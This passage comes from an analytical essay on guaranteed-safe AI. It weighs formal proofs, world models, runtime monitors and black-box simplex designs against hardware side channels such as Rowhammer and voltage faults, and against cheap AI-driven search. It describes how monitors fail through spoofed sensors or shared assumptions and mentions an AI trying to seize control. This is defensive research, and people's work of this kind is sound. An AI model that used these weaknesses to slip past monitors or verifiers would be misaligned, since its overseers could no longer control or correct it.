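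For some threats, nobody can yet supply such limits. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proofs about DNA would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not know what much of our genetic material does, and the calculations would also involve quantum chemistry.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that could reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would need an accurate model of the world, so if such an AI is possible, accurate models are too. But a model that is accurate enough to carry out one plan may not be enough for a verifier, which needs a model that is accurate for every plan the attacker might choose. Requiring the AI to submit each plan in advance reduces what the verifier's model must cover, but it must still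 cover every way the world could respond to that plan.

Omohundro's proposal for DNA avoids the need for a proof about biology. A synthesis machine would make only sequences digitally signed by a body that has approved them. The proof would cover the mechanism that enforces this rule, and people would still judge which sequences are safe by other means. This is far more practical, but it brings back the problem of modeling hardware. The machine has to check signatures correctly and keep its keys secret while an attacker may be altering its voltage or measuring its power consumption. Omohundro would add sensors that erase the keys when they detect tampering, but the proof would need a sound model of these sensors too.

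### Proof as one layer among several

Some specialists in formal methods make the more modest claim that proof is one layer of defence. A proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world, so attacks through side channels remain possible. They would let an AI act only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification set by people. Verified operating systems, network software and power-grid controllers would also slow down an AI that tried to seize control, even if they could not stop it. These specialists do not try to verify the neural network itself, because the effort such proofs require has grown too fast even for toy networks.

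Hatfield-Dodds likewise supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. He doubts that developers who offer only AI tools for writing verified software could compete with those who offer generally capable AI.

The guaranteed safe AI proposal has further layers, including a runtime monitor that compares measurements with the world model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup when they disagree. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also describes a design called black-box simplex, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple, trusted one. Before each action, the verifier checks only that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety afterwards. This requires looking just a few steps ahead, and nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is always safe. The cut-off in the chip example works this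 way, with switching off the power as the trusted response.

A monitor is useful only if the deviation shows up in its measurements while there is still time to act. It also depends on its sensors being accurate, and the attacks on accelerometers produced false readings that looked like ordinary motion. Layers add less protection when they share an assumption. For example, a verified program, a verified operating system and a monitor all depend on the same memory chips if they run on one computer.

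Some engineers think that hardware attacks receive too much weight in these debates. Researchers have published many papers on Rowhammer, but nobody has confirmed such an attack on a home computer outside the laboratory. The attacker's code also has to run on the target's machine, so an owner can remove the threat by refusing to run strangers' code.

That advice is sound where owners can follow it, and it works by restricting the actions available to the adversary. It is not an option for cloud providers or web browsers, whose purpose is to run other people's code. It is also not an option for anyone who lets an AI write and run programs, because the AI then already has the access a Rowhammer attack requires.

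### When search becomes cheap

Attacks that require patient, original search used to be limited by how few people could carry them out. If an AI can do the searching, the number of attempts depends mainly on what each one costs.

Suppose one attempt to break into a network costs $200, so $100,000 pays for 500 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is above 99%. A defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 is therefore of little use against an attacker with that budget.

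Automated systems already find the right settings for voltage faults in seconds or minutes. Their success is not evidence that an AI could discover a new physical effect, which is a harder search than tuning a known one.

Progress in AI also helps the defenders. Omohundro reported in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. By August 2026 an OpenAI model had improved a limit on error-correcting codes that had stood since 1977, so finding proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. A better prover can tighten interval bounds and check larger designs, but it cannot establish that a model includes every relevant effect, because that is an empirical question.

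### What a proof has to supply

A guarantee against such a searcher has to cover every action in the adversary's set A. Even in the chip example, there are too many to list. An attacker who could choose only between two power levels each second would have 2³⁶⁰⁰ possible programs for a single hour, a number with more than a thousand digits.

An invariant makes this unnecessary. Let I be a set of states that are all safe and within the model's regime of validity. If the system starts in I, and the model implies that no action in A can take it from a state in I to one outside, then the system stays in I forever. The proof is by induction, so it can use the model to show that the system stays where the model is valid without being circular. At each step the system is still in I, so the model applies and implies that the next state is also in I. The model must also remain valid during the step,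 so its regime of validity must extend somewhat beyond I.

If we assume the chip has a single temperature, I is the set of temperatures below 50 °C. If the reading is below 45 °C, the true temperature is below 46 °C and cannot reach 50 °C within a second. If the reading is 45 °C or more, the controller cuts the power and the chip stops warming. These two cases cover every possible program.

Covering all of A means that the chip has to switch off earlier than ordinary programs would require, and that a verifier with loose bounds will reject many safe plans. A larger A makes both problems worse, so developers will be tempted to leave out actions that seem far-fetched, even though a capable searcher is likely to try them.

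The designer must also enforce the limits that keep the system in its regime of validity. The calculation for the chip assumes that the supply never delivers more than 200 watts. If software controls that limit and an attacker raises it to 400 watts, the chip can reach 54 °C between readings. The limit therefore has to come from a part that no action in A can change, such as a fuse or a regulator with fixed settings. Such parts cost money and remove options that honest users value. Intel's lock on processor voltage, for example, also stopped owners from lowering the voltage to save power. Physical separation in memory reduces usable capacity, because the guard rows hold no data. If the adversary can reach the hardware, the designer also has to protect the fuse.

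No proof can remove every assumption. The guarantee for the chip depends on its heat capacity, the accuracy of the sensor, the speed of the cut-off and nobody heating the chip from outside. A designer can state each of these as a number with a tolerance, so that others can test it. If 3,000 chips pass a test without a failure, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than one chip in 1,000 would fail it. Supporting a figure of one in a million at the same confidence takes three million chips. Either result applies only to chips from the same production line under the same test, so it does not cover chips that an attacker has tampered with or stresses that the testers did not think of.

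A designer needs less data when a physical law sets the limit, as conservation of energy does for the rate of heating. Otherwise, designers usually widen the safety margin. If the sensor's error could be as large as 3 °C instead of 1 °C, the cut-off has to fall from 45 to 43 °C.

Assumptions can also stop being true as sensors drift and parts wear out. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system only for a fixed period. When the period ends, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A short period makes the proof easier and gives the assumptions less time to fail, but operators must repeat the verification more often and accept an interruption whenever it does not finish in time.
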